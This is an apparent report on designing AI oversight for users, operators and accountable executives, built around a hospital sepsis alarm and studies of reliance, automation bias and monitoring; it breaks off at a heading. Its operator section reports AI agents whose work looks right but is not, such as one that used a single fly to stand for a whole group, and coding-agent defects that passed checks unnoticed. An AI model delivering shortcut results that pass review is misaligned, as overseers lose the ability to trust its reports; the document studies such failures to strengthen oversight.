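# Designing AI oversight for users, operators and accountable decision-makers at once

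## The people who use, monitor and answer for an AI system

AI oversight means monitoring an AI system while people use it and intervening when it goes wrong. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients, banks to score borrowers and armies to recognise targets. In each case, several people depend on the same system in different roles. A user acts on its output. An operator monitors its behaviour and can intervene. An accountable decision-maker, usually an executive, a board member or an official, approves its use and must answer for its failures. Because these people make different decisions, a design that gives one of them all the information she needs can leave the others badly informed. Giving all of them good reason to rely on the system is a problem of design, organisation and partly law.

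### One sepsis alarm, three decisions

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that can damage organs and kill, and it is easy to miss early on. Duke University Hospital in the United States built a program called Sepsis Watch to catch it sooner. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a study of the program, describes a model that uses each patient's record (age, earlier illnesses, laboratory values, vital signs, medication) to estimate every hour how likely the patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. In a hypothetical hospital with a similar system, a nurse or doctor gets the alert, an informatics team maintains the system, and an executive approved it.

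The nurse is the user, and she has to decide whether to act on this alert for this patient. She has seconds to read the score and perhaps minutes to choose between going to the bedside, calling a physician and carrying on with her work. Duke's staff settled on up to four high-risk alerts an hour as the ideal load for a single rapid-response nurse, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. If she dismisses a correct alert, a patient goes untreated while the infection spreads. If she follows a false one, the patient may get antibiotics he does not need, and somebody else waits. Who gets the alert is also a design choice. At another hospital, described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, emergency physicians might have 15 to 20 patients at a time and would see an alert only if they had that patient's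 chart open. Nurses there received the alerts and decided whether to escalate them to someone with more authority. They escalated about 55%.

The informatics team is the operator, and its decisions concern the whole system rather than any one patient. It has to decide, within hours or sometimes days, whether to intervene now by pausing the alerts, moving the threshold that triggers them or calling the vendor. The faults it looks for can be as mundane as a change in how records format their data. Duke staff had to reconcile such changes when they ran Sepsis Watch silently on live data for three months before launch. After launch, a similar change could feed a model wrong values while the nurse's screen looked normal. The system can also go down. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports 99.34% uptime for Sepsis Watch over its six-month pilot,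 which leaves about 29 hours when the absence of an alert gave the nurse no information. A fault that the team misses affects every patient the model scores until somebody catches it, and a needless shutdown removes the warning for all of them.

The executive decides whether to keep the system in use, and for which patients. The executive makes this decision every few months or years, at approval, at renewal and after an incident. A wrong approval puts everyone who passes through the department at risk, and the hospital then has to explain itself to families, regulators or a court. Wrongly refusing a system can also harm patients, but the executive never sees a report of those whom it would have caught. The executive may also want things from the system that the nurse does not, such as better compliance with SEP-1, an American measure of sepsis care. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate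 SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* treats earlier recognition by AI as a way to improve that compliance.

### What counts as human oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a nurse who happens to notice a strange score counts as an overseer only if somebody gave her that job and trained her for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer who has the title but no means of stopping anything is therefore ineffective, and Gaube and colleagues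 warn that poor design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who spots a false result overrides it and corrects the report for that patient. Clinical safety officers review the pattern across many patients. A governance committee can restrict the software to certain groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and report the problem to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues call the radiologist's part real-time oversight. Systemic oversight often uses data collected over days or weeks, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

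An executive who restricts or suspends a system therefore takes part in oversight. The definition of oversight covers monitoring and intervening, but the executive is also answerable, which means having a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to judge it. For example, a hospital could monitor its sepsis alarm very well and still have nobody who can explain why it bought the alarm.

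### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People in all three positions talk of trusting a system, but they can mean different things by it. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses Lee and See's standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and it can occur with little or no trust, as *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) points out. A nurse whose protocol requires her to answer every alert relies on the alarm whether or not she trusts it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a paper for people who test military equipment, adds that it varies with the user's goals, the setting and the level of risk. A sepsis model might deserve a nurse's trust in the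 emergency department but not on the maternity ward.

Some philosophers think we should not talk about trusting AI at all, because only people can be trusted. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) compares two cases. A burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and relies on her to do so again. A man with a chronic illness goes to the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years, confident that she will help. Both rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that the burglar trusts the homeowner. On accounts such as Annette Baier's, the patient also relies on the doctor's good will towards him, which software does not have. Hatherley also argues that trusting a clinician places a duty on her, and that we can blame her if she fails in it. After a fatal misdiagnosis by an AI system, we would instead hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital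 responsible. On this view, people can rely on an AI system much as they rely on the sun to rise, and we should say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) replies by keeping the word "trust" in a broader sense, partly because people ordinarily use it that way, though it grants that talk of trustworthy AI risks making software seem human. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) replies that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. This distinction fits the hospital well. If the alarm fails because the vendor hid a known defect, the vendor, not the alarm, has betrayed the nurse. Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven people who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, and similarly found that other people influenced interviewees' trust more than the system's features did. Fourteen interviewees, recruited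 largely through colleagues and friends, are limited evidence, but the finding is what one would expect if Hatherley is right about where trust belongs.

So the objection is largely correct about blame, but it doesn't answer the practical question. A nurse who agrees that she merely relies on the alarm must still work out when it is sensible to do so.

### Trust conditions

A trust condition is something that must be true of a system, and that a person in a given position must know, for that person to be justified in depending on the system. Hatherley could accept the idea if it were called a reliance condition.

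The definition is based on Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020). *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* argues that trust in an AI system is always trust in a contract, meaning a particular thing the system is supposed to do, and that the contract must be explicit before the trust can be discussed sensibly. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. Researchers can test this by measuring how much people trust the system, secretly making it better or worse, and measuring again. If the nurse trusts the sepsis alarm because its screen looks professional, her trust will stay the same when the model behind the screen gets worse. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the original model was excellent.

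That is why a trust condition needs both truth and knowledge. The contracts differ by position. The nurse needs the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis to be high enough to justify the walk. The informatics team needs failures to leave traces it can see in time to act. The executive needs the system to do more good than harm across the hospital's patients, and needs to be able to justify that belief when somebody asks.

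Much of what people know about an AI system they learn second-hand. *Identifying Roles, Requirements and Responsibilities in Trustworthy AI Systems* (Barclay and Abramson, 2021) traces a chain from the data scientist, through the engineer who trains the model and the firm that integrates it, to the practitioner who uses it. Each party has to rely on evidence from the one before. Hospitals add their own checks. Before Sepsis Watch went live, Duke's clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, 72 hours after the event, to validate the alert threshold. A nurse benefits from such a check even if she has never heard of it, but she needs to know about it, or something like it, to have a reason to act on the score.

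### Earlier divisions by role

On 22 June 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, told a Pentagon symposium on AI that operators must come to trust the systems' outputs, commanders their legal, ethical and moral foundations, and the American people the values built into each application (U.S. Department of Defense, *Deputy Defense Secretary Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2021). Razin and Alexander open with this statement and conclude that each audience needs its own evidence from testing, because what convinces an operator or a commander may not convince a regulator or the public. Hicks's commanders come close to accountable decision-makers, but her operators are what this report calls users, and nobody on her list has the job of monitoring the system itself.

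Researchers in explainable AI, the study of how to make a model's workings understandable to people, had drawn up role lists earlier. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, name six roles: creators, who build the system; operators, who give it inputs and receive its outputs; executors, who make decisions that it informs; decision-subjects, who are affected by those decisions; data-subjects, whose personal data trained it; and examiners, who audit or investigate it. In their loan example, the operators are the staff who deal with applicants, and the executors are the senior employees who set the rules for turning a score into a decision. In their medical example, they disagreed over whether the doctor or the patient was the executor. Creators also maintain the system, and examiners are involved only during an audit or inspection, so this list also lacks a separate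 role for a team that monitors the live system daily.

Later lists group people differently. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) puts an insurer's front-line staff, its director and its clients into one community of "users", which hides differences that matter for oversight. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) uses "decision-makers" to mean direct users, such as a doctor with a risk score, rather than executives. The closest match to the sepsis example is *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), which sorts people by the question they ask of the same output. Analysts and operators ask whether to rely on a claim, challenge it or escalate it, while institutions ask whether they could later defend a decision that drew on it.

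It may be sounder to sort by question than by job. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) proposed describing people by their knowledge, its context and their goals. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) gives that proposal some support. It surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers about what they wanted from transparency in generative AI. The groups wanted much the same things, above all accuracy and privacy. They differed more in what they felt they were getting. Only 28% of end-users thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. What people were deciding also made a difference. The share of builders who put at least one governance feature, such as independent audits, among their top three was 56% when they judged an answer and 77% when they chose between models. Policymakers,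 however, had roughly the same priorities when judging a chatbot's answer about policy as in a low-stakes task. The survey did not cover monitoring teams or hospital executives, so it applies to them only by analogy, but it suggests tying each trust condition first to a decision and then to a job title.

"Operator" is easy to misread in this literature because sources define it differently. For Tomsett and colleagues and for Hicks, it means someone who works with a system's outputs. The EU's AI Act uses it as an umbrella term for several kinds of organisation, including the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market (here the vendor), and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work (here the hospital). Some AI developers use it for a business customer that builds a product on their model. In oversight, the operator is the person or team that monitors a system in use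 and can intervene. The hospital's informatics team fits that description, but the nurse does only if the hospital also gives her that work.

### Double roles and outsiders

Gaube and colleagues stress that one person can hold more than one of their roles. A radiologist who reads a scan with the software's help is a user, and she becomes an overseer when she overrides a false result and reports the pattern. Other jobs combine operating a system with answering for it. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) describes facility managers who must be able to override the AI that runs a building's systems, are legally responsible for safety and comfort, and have to explain failures to tenants or regulators. A person in two roles has two trust conditions to meet, and meeting one does not ensure the other is met. For example, a facility manager may know exactly how to switch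 the system to manual but have no idea whether installing it was defensible.

People affected by an AI system may hold none of the three positions. The septic patient does not act on the alert, cannot pause the system and did not approve it, though he has the most to lose. He needs a way to learn that the system played a part in his care and to challenge the result. Vereschak and colleagues note that a patient who finds an AI-based recommendation unfair may want to change doctors, which assumes that someone told him about it. A patient who sees the score and chooses a treatment because of it has become a user. Regulators and auditors are also outside the three positions. They can demand changes to a system but do not depend on it to do their own work. In *The Knowledge Layer Model*, they ask whether they can reconstruct what the system did without privileged access from the vendor.

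## When a user is justified in relying on an output

A nurse who sees a sepsis alert needs to know how likely that alert is to be right for that kind of patient, and how much time and effort it would take to check. These two facts are the user's trust condition. She needs both to decide whether to act at once or look more closely first, because without them she could only make the right choice by luck or habit.

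### The checking rule

Let p be the chance that an output is right, and L the loss if the user acts on a wrong one. If she never checks, she loses (1 − p) × L on average for each output. Now suppose she checks every output. Each check costs her c, whether or not there is anything to find, and catches an error with probability d. Errors that slip past the check still do their full damage, so on average she loses c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the better policy when it leaves her with the smaller loss, which simplifies to:

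(1 − p) × d × L > c

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. Say that an error costs $1,000, a check costs $10 and a check catches 80% of errors. If the system is right 95% of the time, a check prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40 of loss, so the user should check. If the system is right 99.5% of the time, a check prevents only $4 of loss, so she should not. Checking stops being worthwhile once the system is right more than 98.75% of the time.

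In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) derive a fuller version of this rule. In their model, a worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and verify the result. Her gain from catching an error depends on whether she can then do the task correctly and how much effort redoing it takes, so L has to account for both.

Checking an output is also harder for some users than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that patchy internet access, paywalled journals and expensive mobile data make an answer slower and harder to verify. Two people with the same system and the same stakes can therefore have good reason to behave differently.

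A check will sometimes lead the user to reject a right answer, which the simple rule doesn't account for. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time, her check makes her reject 5% of its right answers, and each of these mistakes costs her $1,000. She then loses 0.95 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $47.50 per output on average, which is more than the $40 that the check saves. She would do better not to check, even if checking were free.

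She may also be able to do without the output. If the system is right 95% of the time, checking still costs her $20 on average, $10 for the check and $10 for the errors it misses. If she can do the job reliably without the AI for $15, she should. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which is about AI agents that act on stored information, proves a general version of this point. It is best to act without checking when little is at stake, and not to act at all when so much is at stake that even a passed check would leave too much risk. Checking is worthwhile only between those extremes, and only if it costs little enough.

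### Why better systems get fewer checks

As p rises, checking any single output becomes less worthwhile, and at some point a sensible user stops. More errors can then get through than before. Over 10,000 outputs, the system that is right 95% of the time makes 500 errors, of which the user's checks catch 400 and miss 100. If an upgrade raises its accuracy to 98.8%, a $10 check would prevent only $9.60 of loss, so she stops checking and all 120 errors get through. She is still better off, since her average cost per output falls from $20 to $12, but 20 more people may be affected by an error, even though nobody has reasoned badly. This can't happen once the system is more than 99% accurate, because it then makes fewer than 100 errors in total.

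Huang and colleagues show that a small difference in ability can switch a worker from verified to unverified delegation. They also show that a worker and her employer can have different thresholds because they bear different losses. If the nurse bears a fifth of the $1,000 loss, a check at 95% accuracy is worth $8 to her and $40 to the hospital and its patients together. She will skip it unless the hospital makes checking easier or gives her another reason to do it. The same arithmetic applies to someone who has to approve each step an AI agent takes.

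There is some evidence that people respond to quality in this way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The rule can explain why they read less carefully but not why they performed worse, which suggests that they overestimated p or underestimated their own ability to catch errors. A user who has stopped checking is also unlikely to notice if the system later gets worse.

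### Calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means relying on outputs when they are good enough for the purpose, and checking or rejecting them when they are not. Researchers often use a stricter standard, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". By that standard, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. This is a good way for researchers, who know the right answers, to measure results over many cases, but it is a poor way to judge one person's decision, because a user at work doesn't know the answers. A nurse who skips a check on a system that is right 99.5% of the time, and happens to get a wrong output, has over-relied by this standard even though her decision was sound.

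Average accuracy is a bad guide to either. Suppose a system is right 99.8% of the time on routine cases and 85% of the time on unusual ones, which make up one case in twenty. Overall it is right about 99.1% of the time. Given the costs above, a user who knows only that figure should check nothing. But checking an unusual case costs $10 and prevents $120 of loss on average. This is why her condition refers to this kind of case.

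High trust doesn't show that people are relying on a system well. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people gave feedback to a system whose accuracy never changed. In one, the system drew boxes around objects in photographs. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong, and everyone thought it got worse over time. When the task was to adjust lists of words that identified a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, people thought the system got better.

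Users can also be satisfied with a display that doesn't improve their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people an AI system's answers to visual puzzles and varied the supporting information shown with them. People who saw the system's probability for each possible answer rated the display clearer than people who saw explanations did, but they did not solve significantly more puzzles than people who saw only the system's answer.

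### Automation bias and unwarranted rejection

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. The checking rule specifies more precisely how much scrutiny that is. If a check costs $10 and would prevent $40 of expected loss, a user who skips it because the answer came from a machine shows automation bias. If the check would prevent only $4 of expected loss, skipping it is not automation bias, even if the output turns out to be wrong.

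One way to measure the bias is to count how often people abandon a right judgment after seeing a wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this method and cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong judgment by 26%. A later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Ten right answers in a row are weak evidence, since a system that is right 90% of the time has about a one in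 three chance of producing them. Still, the researchers set out to mislead the radiologists, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong on 12 mammograms in 40.

Some of what looks like bias may be a response to the effort of correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, as one would expect from anyone weighing effort against benefit. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors, which is harder to defend because their attitude was not evidence that a particular label was correct.

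It is less clear how common automation bias is among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported it and four that found none. Five of the nine recruited online crowdworkers for tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All of those four used experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. So figures from crowdworkers may overstate the problem in a hospital, where staff know the work and care about the result.

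People also reject outputs that they should accept. In one form of this, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, people avoid a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still does better than they do. An unwarranted rejection can do as much damage as an unwarranted acceptance, but it is harder to spot. If a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert and the patient deteriorates, people reviewing the record may conclude only that sepsis is hard to catch.

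### What helps users rely on AI advice

Designers usually try to improve reliance by giving users feedback on past answers, explanations of the current answer or a statement of how certain the system is. Recent experiments support feedback most clearly.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, and could then change their answers. For the first four conversations, some people had a chatbot that always argued for the right answer and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. The fifth conversation showed how much they had come to rely on it. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful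 chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the unhelpful one 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. People relied heavily on the chatbot at first and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors.

The first of these experiments had 123 participants, all psychology students, and the researchers chose questions that people found difficult. A chatbot that is always wrong is also an extreme case. Even so, people who had four conversations with it could not tell from those conversations alone that it was worthless. Many users at work also cannot tell whether an output was right. If a nurse gets antibiotics started after an alert and the patient recovers, she may never find out whether the alert was correct. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that even when people get feedback, they may not change their beliefs, may change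 them too little, or may change them and still rely on the system as before.

Explanations have a more mixed record. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (odds ratio 1.16, one-sided p = .025), an increase in accuracy of about three percentage points, by making people follow the advice more. Participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% and 40.0% of the time, respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Following advice more often improves decisions if the advice is usually right, but the same explanations could have made decisions worse with a system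 that was usually wrong.

Cohen and colleagues found that whether an explanation helps depends on the task. In a study of 27 people solving visual puzzles, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident. On verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test, explanations written by the AI did improve accuracy. Eighty people answered ten questions each, with an AI that was right on six of them. Those who saw the AI's answer with its own explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 55.5% for those who saw an expert's explanation instead and 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. People with the AI's explanations also recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for people with the answer alone. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are unreliable.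 One plausible reason for the contrast is that a reader can follow a verbal argument and find its flaw, whereas a description of a visual pattern is about as hard to check as the pattern itself. Under the checking rule, an explanation is useful if it raises d or lowers c, and only making the answer more convincing does neither.

Stated uncertainty did not reliably improve people's accuracy in any of the three forms tested in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), even though it is an estimate of p and so ought to be the most useful of all. In the study, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. Others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the chatbot was least sure of. The shading made people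 agree with the chatbot more, and the scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or follow links to check the answer.

### Humans and AI together

These experiments are part of a longer line of research on whether a person with an AI system does better than either alone. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts, the losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Combinations tended to beat both parties when the human was stronger, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was stronger. Studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, which left open whether newer systems would change the results.

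On average, people working with AI have not outperformed the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier review for generative AI, with almost no overlap in studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures are provisional. Results also varied widely between experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, though the researchers caution that this is a correlation.

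In the used-car experiment, participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every piece of advice, but they were right only 61.8% to 66.9% of the time, depending on what they saw. They overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all decisions and right advice in 20.8%, so their checks lowered accuracy overall, as in the example where a user rejects too many right answers. This doesn't mean that people should always defer to the stronger system, because a person who can tell which cases it gets wrong adds something that average accuracy does not measure. But asking a person to look at every output does not guarantee that they can tell which ones are wrong.

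### When the user cannot judge the output

Some users cannot tell a right output from a wrong one. A patient reading an AI summary of his scan may be in this position, and so may a manager who has asked for computer code he cannot read. For such users d is zero, so checking prevents no loss, and under the rule they should not check, however unreliable the system is.

A user who cannot find errors in an output wastes her time checking it, but that does not justify relying on it. If the system is right 95% of the time and each error costs $1,000, she loses an average of $50 each time she acts on an output. She has to compare that with the cost of doing without the output or asking someone who can judge it. If an expert charges $30 and catches 90% of errors, the expert prevents an average loss of $45, so she should ask. If no expert is available and doing without the output would cost less than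 $50, she should not use it.

To make either comparison, she needs an estimate of p, which she cannot get from the output. She has to get it from a record of how the system did on similar cases, or from somebody who has tested it. Without such a record, people judge by what they can see. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned university courses with a simulated human adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course, and in some of those an AI system caught the mistake. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule. Advisers who made a mistake lost participants' trust, but the AI system gained none for correcting them. Participants judged the adviser by a visible mistake and gave little weight to the safeguard that had made the advice dependable.

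### When the confidence statement is unreliable

A user may receive a well-written answer labelled 99% certain. If she puts that figure into the rule, she expects a $10 check to prevent only $8 of loss, so she skips it. But if answers with that label are right only 90% of the time, the check would have prevented $80 of loss on average.

A language model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. Newer models may do better, but Villavicencio and colleagues still describe current methods as often overconfident when the answer is wrong. A confidence figure that hardly varies doesn't help the user choose which answers to check. Yet in an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied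 Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their own decisions depended more on how certain the AI was than on whether it was right.

Supporting evidence can mislead in the same way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the system's answer, and apparent support was generally a good sign. The system was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated them saw support, and on 65.8% of the rest. But when a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system,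 and in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small and the physicians' own ratings defined the groups, so this does not prove that the sources changed anyone's mind, but it does suggest that d is not a fixed property of the user. A physician who checks an answer against the system's own sources may catch most ordinary errors and miss the ones that look well supported.

The user needs a check that does not depend on what the system reports about itself, and a better figure than the confidence shown on the screen. That figure should be the share of past answers with the same stated confidence that turned out to be correct. People can learn to make this correction themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI system was right and found out immediately after each judgment. They learned to adjust for overconfident and underconfident systems, and even for one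 that was more often wrong when it was more confident. At work, though, users may learn the correct answer weeks later or never, and a single nurse, for example, sees few of the cases. Telling a system that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time takes dozens of outputs with known outcomes. A hospital that records those outcomes can show the corrected figure next to each alert.

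## When an operator can notice a failure and stop it

The hospital's informatics team is justified in relying on the sepsis alarm only if the team has good reason to think its members would notice a serious failure and could stop it in time. This is the operator's trust condition. High accuracy doesn't satisfy it, because an accurate system can still fail in ways nobody notices.

### Knowledge, observation, control and intervention

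Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, divides effective oversight of AI agents into four components. Knowledge means understanding what the system can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls change. Observation means being able to see and interpret what it is doing, including the steps between the request and the result. Control means being able to direct it, for example by limiting the data it can reach. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to pause it, redirect it, undo its work or shut it down. The report is mostly about users who supervise their own agents and are therefore also operators.

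An operator who lacks one component gets little benefit from the others. For example, a change in the format of laboratory results could make the sepsis model treat every result as missing and produce scores that are too low. If the informatics team doesn't know how the model handles missing results, it may see the format change and not realize that it matters. If the team knows this but monitors only whether the system is running, it will not see the problem. If it sees the problem but only the vendor can switch the model off, it has to wait for the vendor. If it can do all of this but checks the data only once a week, it will act after patients have been harmed.

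Passi and Singh found that builders of the agents they observed concentrated on intervention and sometimes control. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, but operators who cannot tell when to pause an agent get little help from a pause button.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also gives four conditions, but they describe the person overseeing the system. She needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects, and epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to choose the right action. She also needs self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk. Epistemic access covers both knowledge and observation in Passi and Singh's list, and causal power covers control and much of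 intervention. Separating knowledge from observation is useful because training can help a team that misunderstands the model, while a team that cannot see the model's inputs needs a better display.

Passi and Singh's list includes nothing like self-control or fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. She may have excellent displays and a working stop button and still miss a failure. They also imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly, and who would be more dangerous with more knowledge and control. A more ordinary case would be a hospital team whose bonus depends on keeping the alarm running.

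Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so an operator who lacks one of them may get the blame for a failure without being responsible for it. People seem to feel this too. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

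### Failures that look like successes

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The scientists set them a task and examine the agents' results and logs afterward, rather than watching them continuously.

One task used data from videos of fruit flies moving while a light went on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. It produced a tidy file with figures in the range the team had decided to accept. The scientists discovered only by going through its steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. On other data, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer, and the team would have had no reason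 to expect this from checking the output alone.

In another task the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher's quick test for this kind of analysis was to plot the positions of the left and right legs. They alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. But the plot doesn't reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

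A full log would contain evidence of such an error, but the operator would have to find it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take roughly half an hour to read. The leg plot is more useful than such a log because a scientist chose it to reveal a particular failure and can read it in seconds.

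The laboratory also debated how much of the method to specify in advance. A short prompt left the agent free to choose a bad method, but a long one could, in the words of the project's supervisor, "smuggle a solution" and make the test meaningless. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but cost more to run. An operator who relies on advance instructions can rule out only the mistakes she has thought of.

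This fieldwork shows how failures can escape a check, but one laboratory cannot show how often they do. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often failures escaped in an experiment where 36 people used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect that passed them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

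Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Most participants were intermediate programmers working on unfamiliar code in a laboratory, so professionals may do better. Even so, asking operators how confident they are can't establish that they would notice a failure.

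### The arithmetic of rare failures

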